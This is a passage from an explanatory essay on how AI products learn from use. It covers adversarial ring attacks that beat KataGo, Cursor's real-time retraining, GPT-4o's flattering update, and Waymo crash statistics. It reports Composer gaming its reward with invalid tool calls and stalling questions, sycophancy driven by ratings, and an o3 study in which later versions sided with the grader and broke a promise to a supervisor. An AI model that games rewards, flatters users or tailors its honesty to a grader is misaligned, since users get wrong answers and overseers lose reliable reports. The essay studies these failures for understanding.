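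4. It fills the last empty points next to the ring and captures the whole of it, which usually decides the game.

KataGo could save the ring by capturing the small group inside it, and it often has many turns in which to do so.

KataGo's strength depends on how many positions it examines before each move. The researchers estimate that it is already much stronger than any human player at 4,096 positions, but the attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games at that setting. At 10 million positions, which take more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games. The researchers also took five games that KataGo had lost, returned to the last position in each where it could still have won, and let it examine a billion positions. It chose a losing move all five times.

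KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game. Often it lowered this estimate only one move before losing the ring, so the estimate gave no useful warning.

The attacker plays badly, although it beats a program that no professional can beat on equal terms. One of the researchers, a novice, beat the attacker, and after more than 2,300 games on a public Go server it ranked at about a novice's level.

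Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player on the team, studied records of the attacker's games and learned to do the same thing. Without help from a computer, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program on the server, a version of KataGo that other people had set up. Pelrine even won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other people have since beaten several other leading Go programs in the same way.

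### Why self-play did not expose the fault

Suppose KataGo's network rates a ring of stones as safe when it is not. In self-play the opponent uses the same network, so it also rates the ring as safe and is unlikely to try to surround it. The ring survives, its owner often wins, and training reinforces the wrong rating.

Setting up the attack also requires early moves that would lose against a sensible opponent, and self-play trains a program not to make such moves. Wang and colleagues expected any weakness in KataGo to be hard to find, because self-play would already have removed the easy ones.

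Go therefore meets most of the conditions under which human errors shrink. Feedback is prompt and correct, and the program retains what it learns in its weights. But similar cases also have to recur, and this one hardly ever occurred in self-play.

### Three defenses and the attacks that beat them

David Wu, KataGo's developer, tried to give the program the practice it lacked. From December 2022, he started about one in 1,250 of its self-play games from a position where a ring attack was already under way. By May 2023, KataGo beat the original attacker in 94.1% of 2,000 games without searching ahead, according to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. But after Wang and colleagues trained their attacker further against the repaired program, the attacker used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games in which KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move.

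In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested later versions of this defense and two other defenses. In one, KataGo and an attacker took turns training against each other for nine rounds. In the other, the researchers replaced KataGo's network, which builds up its evaluation from small neighborhoods of the board, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

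| Defense | Attack | Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (June 2022) | Original ring | 4,096 | 97% |
| Attack positions in training (December 2023) | New ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| The same | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Attack positions in training (May 2024) | Larger ring | 4,096 | 75% |
| The same | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | Final attacker | 4,096 | 59% |
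| The same | Final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| The same | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | New ring | 65,536 | 78% |

Each row has a different attacker, so the rise from 65% to 75% doesn't show that KataGo was getting worse. Every attacker that beat one of KataGo's own versions took far less computation to train than that version did. The attacker in the May 2024 rows, for example, took 9% as much.

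The gift attack exploited a new kind of weakness. KataGo gave away two stones for no reason, and a rule against repeating an earlier position then stopped it from taking stones back. The attack worked less well when KataGo searched further. Wu added examples of the gift attack and the new ring to KataGo's training in February 2024.

After nine rounds of training, KataGo beat all nine attackers it had trained against, losing only a few percent of games. The final attacker, trained to beat this last version, still won most games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move. The separately trained attacker needed less than 5% as much computation as the version it beat. It won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but only 4% when KataGo examined 4,096. The training also weakened KataGo's ordinary play, and the original version won 66% of games against the hardened one.

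Tseng and colleagues think training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually remove the weakness. Finding those attacks is difficult because training the attackers took 18 times as much computation as training KataGo to resist them.

The original attacker, trained against a network of a different design, also beat the vision transformer, but in only 2.5% of games. The researchers concluded that the usual network design did not cause the weakness and that self-play was a likely cause.

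Self-play is probably not the whole cause, however. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained two networks on a million games between strong human players. On 24 recorded attack games, they estimated the attack's chance of success at 70% against a network of the usual design and 24% against one that mixed in transformer layers. The first network was still easy to fool, though it had never learned from self-play. Strong players seldom build or lose such rings, so their games may be just as poor a source of practice. The mixed design looks promising, but Ju and colleagues tested it only on old attacks, which the other defenses also handled well.

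Each defense worked against the attack it was built for, and most made new attacks harder or more compute-intensive, but none removed the general weakness to rings. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' summary of this work, KataGo's developer pointed out that the separately trained attacker and the one that beat the vision transformer both still captured rings.

### Where the programs stand in 2026

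At the end of 2025, researchers still listed the attacks among the known flaws of Go programs, for example in *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025). KataGo has since released a transformer-based network. AI Sensei, a company that sells game analysis, reports in *Transformers are here* that the network plays much better and makes fewer mistakes in complicated fights. Nobody seems to have published a test of it against a newly trained attacker, and the earlier transformer's results are a reason not to assume it would withstand one.

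Tsai and colleagues changed what a program practices. AlphaZero starts every game from an empty board, whereas people go back over the positions where they went wrong. The researchers therefore had their program restart many of its games from positions with high regret, which they define as

regret = average of (evaluation − final result)² over the rest of the game

If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, a program that estimates its chance of winning at 0.99 throughout a game has a regret of about 0.98 if it loses and 0.0001 if it wins. Training with this method raised a well-trained program's win rate against KataGo on a small 9-by-9 board from 69.3% to 78.2%, while ordinary training brought no improvement.

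This is a better way to practice, but it would probably miss the ring weakness. A position has high regret only if the game's result contradicts the program's evaluation, and the result usually matches the evaluation when neither side attacks the ring. The method can also pick positions that the program considered but never played, though it has to estimate their regret from games the program did play. The experiment could not have tested this, because the original ring attack works only on boards of at least 12 by 12.

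### Does a machine-made attack matter in ordinary use?

These weaknesses mostly do not matter to someone who uses KataGo to review their own games, because the positions the attacker creates will hardly ever come up against normal opponents. Amateurs and professionals used KataGo heavily for three years after its release in 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, no one exploited them. Finding the ring attack took the equivalent of about six years of computing on a single graphics processor.

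But the fault was there throughout those three years, and a record of ordinary games could not have revealed it. A million normal games without a lost ring would be good evidence that normal opponents don't attack rings, but we could learn almost nothing from them about what happens when one does. Against the trained attacker, KataGo lost 97 games in 100.

The compute-intensive search also has to happen only once. Afterwards, a person can learn the method from game records and use it against programs whose weights they have never seen. The invented package names described earlier carry a similar risk, since an attacker has a reason to look for inputs that ordinary users rarely notice. The danger is smaller where nobody gains from a failure, though a change in the inputs could still trigger a weakness by accident.

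Some weaknesses appear even when no opponent is trying to exploit them. In a ladder, one player chases a group of stones in a zigzag across the board. Go teachers explain ladders to beginners, yet ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against leading professionals, often misplayed them.

### What a person learns from one loss

According to Tseng and colleagues, an amateur can defend against these attacks almost every time. In most cases, the defender only has to capture the small group inside the ring before the attacker captures the ring. This simple rule works just as well when the ring is larger or the group inside it has a different shape. KataGo trained on such positions for well over a year and still lost to variants that look only slightly different to a person.

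The researchers didn't test how many losses a human expert would need before learning to watch for the trick. One would often be enough, since the loss is dramatic and its cause is easy to see afterwards. The expert would then watch for encircled rings, even if the next attacker used a version of the trick the expert hadn't seen.

Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, adjusted quickly in a July 2026 match against KataGo, though the match had nothing to do with rings. Shin played three games with a two-stone head start and had five hours per game, while KataGo had only 20 seconds per move. Shin lost the first game badly. According to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), Shin then switched to a more cautious plan, opening the second game with a long standard sequence that filled up space and left KataGo less room to catch up. Shin won that game by four and a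 half points and then won the third. PC Gamer's *Go grandmaster becomes first human to win series against advanced AI engine* calls the series win the first of its kind. Three games are too few to rule out luck, but Shin changed plans after a single defeat, while KataGo presumably used the same weights throughout.

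## Products retrained on their users' reactions

A few companies retrain a product's model every few hours on what users do, rather than waiting for the next big release. Such a product comes closest to a clerk who learns on the job. Whether it makes fewer errors depends on how accurately its users' reactions reflect those errors.

### Code suggestions that people accept or ignore

The code-completion model Cursor Tab predicts the programmer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor. The programmer presses the Tab key to accept a suggestion or ignores it and keeps typing. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains how the company trains the model on these reactions.

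Suppose Cursor wants the model to show a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of acceptance. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75 points, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is above zero exactly when p is above 25%. Kalai and colleagues' proposal for grading tests works the same way. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and accounts for the size of the suggestion.

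Training then makes the rewarded behavior more likely. Training requires reactions to the current version of the model, so after each update Cursor releases the new version to users and collects new data. Each round takes an hour and a half to two hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01), and nearly all of the improvement came from dropping suggestions that people didn't want. Cursor did not publish the acceptance rates, but if users had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, the new model would show 79 for the same amount of work, of which users would accept about 30 and reject 49, down from 70.

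Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of quality, because a programmer can accept code and delete it a minute later, or leave a bug in it for months. GitHub originally built its rival product, Copilot, to maximize the acceptance rate. According to GitHub's *The road to better completions*, the company later realized that this could favor many short, simple suggestions, and began to also count how much accepted code stayed in the program.

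### An agent that avoided bad marks

In March 2026, Cursor described using the same approach for Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of interactions, converts users' responses into rewards and updates the weights. It then tests whether the new version has become worse at anything, and releases it if the results are good.

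In a test on live users, the retrained Composer's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages. The gains are modest, and Cursor gives no margins of error.

Composer also learned two ways to score well without doing better work. One involved tool calls, the instructions it issues to read a file or run a command. Cursor at first discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer could avoid a low score on a task it was likely to fail by making an invalid call. Training reinforced these calls until Cursor began counting them as failures.

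The other trick, which was harder to spot, was to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it could not lose points for code it didn't write. A clerk judged only on errors in booked invoices could do the same by sending every difficult invoice back to the supplier with a query. Cursor noticed that Composer was editing less and changed the reward.

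Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are less likely to succeed with real users than in a simulation, because people who are trying to get work done will object. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition. It is far from certain that the reward does capture this, and the uncertainty matters most when users like the fault.

### The update that flattered people

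On April 24, 2025, OpenAI started rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised everything they said. One mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and ChatGPT replied that it "has potential" (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, *New York Times*, 2025). Researchers call this tendency to flatter and agree sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledged that the updated model also fueled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

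OpenAI trains its chat models on several reward signals at once, which measure whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and liked by users. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but OpenAI believes that this signal and the update's other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

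OpenAI called this an early assessment. Each change had looked beneficial individually, and OpenAI published no experiment that removed them one at a time. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a simpler diagnosis from inside the company, that the training had given too much weight to conversations users liked.

The update had passed most of OpenAI's checks.

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
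| Automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Focused mostly on harm by malicious users |
| Trial with a small share of users | Users liked the model and came back more often |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said that it felt slightly off |
| Test for flattery | None in the release process |

OpenAI says its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag flattery, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report, citing three employees, that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone set up a chat channel to discuss the problem. In both accounts, OpenAI put users' favorable reaction ahead of the testers' doubts.

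Trial users had preferred the model, but the public objected to it within days. The people who complained online may not have been typical. A compliment that is pleasant once can also become irritating when repeated, and a rating of a single reply doesn't measure that. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and not enough on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

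OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the Sunday night and began restoring the previous version the next day. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that version, from March, was also flattering. OpenAI kept it to preserve its gains in mathematics, science and coding.

The company then added tests for flattery to its release process. It promised to block releases over behavior problems even when user trials looked good, to take hands-on testing more seriously, and to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. None of these remedies relies on collecting more thumbs-up ratings.

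GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default that August. It was less validating, and some users complained that it was cold. In October, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A company can therefore stop training on thumbs-up ratings and still face pressure to please users.

### How honest ratings can reward a wrong answer

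Programmers usually know what they were about to type, so they can see at once when a code suggestion is wrong, and accepting it would make more work for them. Many people ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer. They can rate the answer just as quickly, but their rating may reflect how much they liked it rather than whether it was right.

Suppose 100 self-employed people each tell a chatbot that they plan to claim their whole home internet bill as a business expense, and ask if that's allowed. The tax rules in this example allow only the share they use for work, so the correct answer is "No, only part of it", which is unwelcome news. The chatbot could give the wrong answer, "Yes, good thinking", to please them. Twenty of the 100 know enough to recognize that it's wrong.

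| Who is rating | Thumbs-up for the pleasing wrong answer | Thumbs-up for the unwelcome right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20 people who can see the error | 10% | 90% |
| 80 people who can't | 80% | 40% |
| All 100 | 66% | 50% |

Everyone rates honestly, yet the wrong answer wins by 16 percentage points. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyze what training does with such a gap. In the ideal case, a model trained to earn more reward without straying too far from its starting point ends up with

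new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × reward)

Here β is how strongly the training favors answers with higher reward. Suppose the reward is the share of thumbs-up ratings, and the model originally gave the wrong answer 30% of the time. With β at 10, the odds of the wrong answer rise by a factor of about 5 (e^(10 × 0.16)), so the model gives it 68% of the time. With β at 20, the figure is 91%.

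Collecting a million more ratings from the same mix of people would only measure the 16-point gap more precisely. Raising the share of raters who can see the error would help. With these numbers, the two answers tie when a third of the raters can see it. If half can, the right answer leads 65% to 45%, and training with β at 10 cuts the proportion of wrong answers from 30% to about 5%.

Shapira and colleagues looked for such gaps in publicly available reward models, the programs that predict which answers people will prefer. They used questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the AI's answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. The reward models scored the agreeing replies higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Choosing the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common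 on those questions and less common on the rest.

They also suspect that the problem is worst when the person who asked the question rates the answer, because the same misconception then affects both the question and the rating. They have not tested this, but a chatbot's thumbs-up button collects ratings from the person who asked. An independent grader is less likely to share that person's misconception.

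### How much of the flattery comes from ratings

People prefer agreement less strongly than the GPT-4o episode might suggest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge how much each reply agreed with the user in three collections of human preferences. In Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote between two replies, voters chose the reply that agreed more with the user in 28% of comparisons and the one that agreed less in 20%. In the rest, both replies agreed with the user equally.

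Much of this preference for agreeable replies was reasonable because the user was right. But when Chatbot Arena users made moral or interpersonal claims that the judge considered invalid, the more agreeable reply's lead grew to 23 points. In Community Alignment, which collects judgments from annotators in five countries, the less agreeable reply led by 2 points on such claims. The effect of ratings therefore depends heavily on who gives them and what they are asked to judge.

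Meta ran a more controlled experiment than OpenAI's accidental one. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies from Meta's chatbot would receive a heart. Users gave hearts to about one reply in 1,000, often to end a conversation warmly. The researchers then trained three versions of a chatbot that differed only in how much weight the predicted hearts carried.

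Giving hearts a small weight in training raised the number of hearts from live users by 9.7%, and a larger weight raised it by 28%. Both versions scored lower on helpfulness and safety, and helpfulness fell further with the larger weight. The chatbot's tone became more bubbly, and too much emphasis on hearts led to repetitive endings such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Training on hearts could also penalize a chatbot for correctly refusing a dangerous request, since people seldom reward a refusal. Because nothing else differed between the versions, the experiment is good evidence that training on users' approval can make a product both more popular and less helpful.

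Removing the ratings would not remove all of the flattery. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three families of open models at each stage of their training. Before preference training, the models already scored at least 92% as high on sycophancy as they did after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

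Much of the flattery must therefore have come from the earlier stages, in which models learn from ordinary text and from examples of good replies. These were research models with 3 to 8 billion weights that weren't retrained on their own users' ratings, so the result doesn't rule out ratings as a cause of GPT-4o's flattery. It does suggest that a developer who wants less flattery should check the example replies as well as the ratings.

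### Models that side with the grader

This kind of training might also teach a model, more generally, to work out what its grader rewards and produce it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call this tendency reward-seeking and tested for it in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a paper from OpenAI and the AI safety organization Apollo Research. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards helpful work, a reward-seeking model behaves the same as one that aims to help its user.

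The researchers therefore made the two conflict. They took a saved version of OpenAI's o3 and trained two copies of it on invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. One copy's documents claimed that the automated program that grades code rewards double quotation marks, while users prefer single ones. The other copy's documents claimed the reverse. Neither style is better, so the difference between the copies shows whose supposed preference the model follows:

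grader gap = share of double quotes when the grader likes them and users don't − share when users like them and the grader doesn't

A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers measured this gap in four versions of o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement learning run. They tested three such matters of style, as well as conflicts between the grader and either OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. On average over 14 coding tests, the later versions sided more with the grader, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little.

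Another test involved honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and the job then turned out to be impossible without it. The full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
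|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's honesty depended far more than the early version's on what it believed the grader wanted. An honesty test might still have rated the late version the better model, because with the second belief it broke its promise less often.

The results come from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the other two. The saved versions also had no safety training, so they were not the o3 that customers used.

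The experiment also did not involve retraining on customers' reactions. The grader in the invented documents was a program that scores code, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested. Their results can't show that ChatGPT or Composer tries to please whoever rates it, or that a product with fixed weights becomes more inclined to do so as people use it.

They give companies that retrain on a score a reason to look for the tendency. Training can reinforce a trick that happens to avoid bad marks even if the model has no representation of a grader, so Composer's broken tool calls don't prove the tendency. But when Højmark and colleagues tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that another group had trained until it cheated on coding tests, its average grader gap on one point of style was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. Cursor could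 run the same test on saved versions of Composer from before and after its retraining.

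## Driverless cars and learning across a fleet

Driverless taxis should be at least as likely as any other AI product to become more reliable with operating experience. A collision is clearly a failure, whereas a chatbot's users may praise a wrong answer. The taxis also record what happens around them, so their maker can usually work out what went wrong. Since all the cars run much the same software, a lesson from one of them can improve the rest.

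Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, is the only driverless-taxi company in the United States that publishes its driverless mileage. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel.

### From one car's mistake to a new release

Suppose a driverless car in Phoenix fails to stop for a road worker's handheld stop sign because a parked truck hides half of it. This mistake can lead to a change in every car in the fleet through five steps.

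1. **Logging.** The car's cameras and other sensors record the scene. A passenger may complain, or software that reviews the recordings may flag the incident.
2. **Simulation.** Engineers replay the scene on a computer and vary it, for example by moving the truck or changing the time of day.
3. **A change.** They retrain the driving model on these scenes or add a rule. In the meantime, they can keep the cars off that street.
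4. **Testing.** They run the new software on old scenes as well as new ones. A car that brakes for anyone holding something red would pass the new test and cause rear-end collisions.
5. **Release.** If the software passes, the company sends it to the fleet.

The learning happens at the company, and no car corrects its own mistakes between releases.

*Waymo Safety Methodology*, an outside summary, describes the system that Waymo announced in December 2025. The system has three parts, called the driver, the simulator and the critic, all built on one large AI model. Waymo checks every candidate release against set criteria for the vehicle, its driving behavior and the company's operations.

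Simulation matters because serious crashes are too rare to learn much from. Waymo's researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with the company's software in place of one driver. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who had started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. A company can therefore test its software on crashes that none of its cars has had, although the results depend on the accuracy of the simulation.

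Minor collisions are more common than serious ones, so they show a change in performance after fewer miles. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes 6.1 million miles driven with trained operators on board. Waymo used the rates of minor collisions, both real and simulated, from such driving to track long-term improvement.

### How Waymo compares its cars with people

Waymo reports that its cars had 82% fewer crashes involving an injury than human drivers would have had over the same distance. The calculation is

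reduction = 1 − (Waymo's crash rate ÷ human crash rate)

Through June 2026, Waymo's rate was 0.67 injury crashes per million miles and the human rate was 3.77. The published percentages imply that average drivers would have had about 1,024 injury crashes over the miles Waymo's cars drove, while Waymo's cars had 183.

The Waymo figure comes from federally required crash reports and includes crashes that were the other driver's fault. The human figure comes from police and mileage records for the counties where Waymo operates. City centers are more dangerous than suburbs, so Waymo gives more weight to human crash rates in the places where its cars drive most. It excludes freeways from the comparison.

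About 32% of injury crashes between human drivers never reach the police, and Waymo raises the human rate to allow for them. Without that adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 and the reduction would still be 74%. Crashes in which an airbag opened were also down by 82%, with no such adjustment.

Waymo's own researchers developed much of this method and published it in peer-reviewed journals, but an independent check is still valuable. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, did one using crashes from 2021 to 2024. It excluded duplicate reports and scrapes that people wouldn't normally report to the police. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a reduction of 68% in all remaining crashes and 81% in injury crashes, over about 50 million driverless miles. The injury figure is almost the same as Waymo's.

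The results varied by city. Waymo had 76% fewer police-reportable crashes than human drivers in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo (2025) points out that police records in California miss many crashes without injuries, which would make the state's human drivers look safer than they are.

Critics also question whether the average driver is the right standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. The age of the cars seems to explain little of the gap between Waymo and human drivers. In an insurance study that Waymo cites, its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven vehicles overall and 90% fewer than the newest ones. Waymo has no comparable figure for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles such people drive.

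Other differences favor people. Waymo's fleet does about four times as much of its driving overnight as the average person, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. Crashes are more common overnight, and the human benchmark doesn't adjust for time of day. But the cars drive only on roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026), and its main cities get hardly any snow.

### Has the crash rate fallen with more miles?

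The 82% figure combines all of Waymo's driverless miles and software releases, so it can't show whether the cars have improved. Waymo's reports for the periods to September 2025, December 2025 and June 2026 give some idea of whether they have.

| Data through | Driverless miles | Injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Reduction | Airbag crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
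| September 2025 | 127.2 million | 0.74 | 3.97 | 81% | 0.31 |
| December 2025 | 170.7 million | 0.71 | 3.90 | 82% | 0.28 |
| June 2026 | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 0.29 |

Each row includes all the miles in the rows above it, which hides recent changes. Subtracting the September totals from the June totals gives the crash rate for the newer miles alone. The next table does this for the four cities in all three reports, so it leaves out Atlanta, which Waymo added in 2026.

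| City | Injury crashes per million miles, through September 2025 | October 2025 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.58 (33 crashes) | 0.53 (19 crashes) |
| San Francisco area | 0.88 (34) | 0.48 (21) |
| Los Angeles | 0.90 (23) | 0.84 (35) |
| Austin | 0.63 (4) | 0.48 (7) |
| All four | 0.74 (94) | 0.60 (82) |

The rate fell in every city, and by 18% overall. But with so few crashes, chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in five. San Francisco accounts for nearly all of the fall. In the other three cities combined, the rate went from 0.68 to 0.66.

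Much of the improvement in San Francisco may have come from driving in safer places. Waymo's human benchmark for the area depends on where its cars drive. It was 7.9 injury crashes per million miles through September 2025, but works out to only about 5.6 for the newer miles. Across all four cities, the benchmark fell by 14%, so Waymo's injury rate improved by only about 5% relative to people driving in the same places. This estimate is rough because revisions to the human data could also have changed the benchmark.

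Airbag crashes barely changed. The four cities had 39 in the first 127 million miles and another 39 in the next 136 million.

The most encouraging trend is in crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. Judging by the percentages, Waymo had three of these by September 2025 and still three by June 2026, although its mileage had more than doubled. At the earlier rate, it would have had three or four more. But Waymo counts a crash as one of these only after a police report confirms the injury, so some recent cases may be missing.

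Changes in reporting rules and differences in road type are common problems with such comparisons, but they matter less here. Since June 2025, federal rules have not required companies to report some minor collisions, but companies must still report every crash with an injury or an opened airbag. Freeway driving shouldn't have much effect either, since Waymo's comparison covers surface streets.

Older data don't show a steep fall either. Waymo's researchers found an 80% reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers after 7.1 million miles, according to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). The method has changed, but Waymo's lead over human drivers seems to have grown very little while its mileage grew nearly fortyfold. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) looked at all companies' autonomous driving in California from December 2020 to November 2024. Incidents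 per mile declined, but not by enough to rule out chance.

The most likely explanation is that the cars did most of their learning before these records begin. Waymo started as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in 2020. In between, its cars practiced in simulation and on roads with a person ready to take over. A new human driver, by contrast, does much of the learning in the first months of driving alone.

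The remaining crashes may also be harder for Waymo to prevent. Of the 183 injury crashes, 88 were rear-end collisions. Waymo had 48% fewer of these than human drivers, compared with 96% fewer collisions at intersections. Teenagers' rear-end collisions fell slowly too, because a driver can't do much about being hit from behind. The title of Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, which is based on 78 reports of crashes with an injury or a deployed airbag, suggests that human drivers cause much of the remaining trouble. A flat crash rate may therefore mean that Waymo is near the lowest rate possible on roads it shares with people, not that it has stopped fixing faults.

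### Passing stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers normally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In 2025, video from Atlanta showed a Waymo driving around one. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, opened an investigation that October.

Waymo told NHTSA that it had updated the software in every affected car by November 17, before it filed a formal recall on December 10. The recall covered 3,067 cars, according to Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*.

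But the cars kept passing buses. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) describes a defect that could make a car pass a bus after first slowing down or stopping. So the cars had probably noticed the bus but misjudged when they could go. On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a review of whether the repair had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the repair.

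The repair may still have helped. Waymo drove more miles between October 2025 and June 2026 than in all the years before, so most incidents could have come after November 2025 even if the error had become somewhat rarer per mile. Measuring the change would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars encountered, which nobody has published. NHTSA's filing also omits the total number of incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

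St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, reports that school officials counted 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta, and that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citations since March 2026. A later software change may have helped. But those months include the summer vacation, and police can't issue a citation for a violation that nobody reports. NHTSA has not yet decided whether the repair was adequate.

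Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions, so these violations would not appear in its crash rate. Crash rates are a poor measure of dangerous errors that usually don't cause a crash. A car could pass a hundred stopped buses without hitting anyone before a child stepped out in front of it.

### Freeway closures

Waymo carried passengers on freeways in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. On November 11, 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety".

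Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describes the two incidents behind the ban. Three Waymos drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. On Highway 280, a Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Waymo said the Highway 101 incident involved no injuries or collisions.

The department objected mainly that the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones, despite Waymo's earlier corrective actions and restrictions. With the ban, safety problems had halted Waymo's freeway rides in California twice in 2026, Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* reports. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the ban will stay until Waymo corrects the problems.

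Construction zones are hard to learn from because crews move the cones, signs and open lanes as the work proceeds. A rule that handles one closure may fail at the next, much as KataGo learned to resist one ring attack and then lost to a slightly different one. This would explain why several corrections were not enough, but nobody outside Waymo has shown that it is what went wrong.

Waymo's 82% figure does not show that its cars are safe on freeways, because the comparison excludes freeway driving. The company says it has too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. Young drivers' crash rates rose when a full license let them drive in new conditions, and a driverless car's safety record on one kind of road may likewise not hold on another.

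### One flaw or one repair in every car

Three cars entering the same closure is more worrying than three cars making unrelated mistakes. If three human drivers each have an independent 1% chance of misreading a closure, all three would misread the same one about once in a million closures. Three cars with identical software that misreads one closure in 100 could all drive into that closure if they approach it in similar conditions. The average number of errors is the same in both cases, but the cars' errors come in groups.

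A shared flaw can also affect cities where nobody has yet seen it. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that after California's order, Waymo paused freeway rides in its other markets too. This was a reasonable precaution because the cars share a driving system, whereas three people ignoring cones in California would be no reason to take every human driver in Phoenix off the freeway.

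A faulty software update could introduce a new error in thousands of cars overnight, while a human driver's bad habit affects only one car. A company can reduce this risk by sending each update to a few cars first, though a fault that shows up only near school buses or roadworks may not appear in a small trial.

A car that joins a driverless fleet starts with the software that the others already use, so it does not have to start as a beginner. In Atlanta, Waymo's cars had seven injury crashes in their first 8.6 million driverless miles, 87% fewer than the human benchmark for the same places. Seven is a small number, but the cars showed no sign of a beginner's high crash rate.

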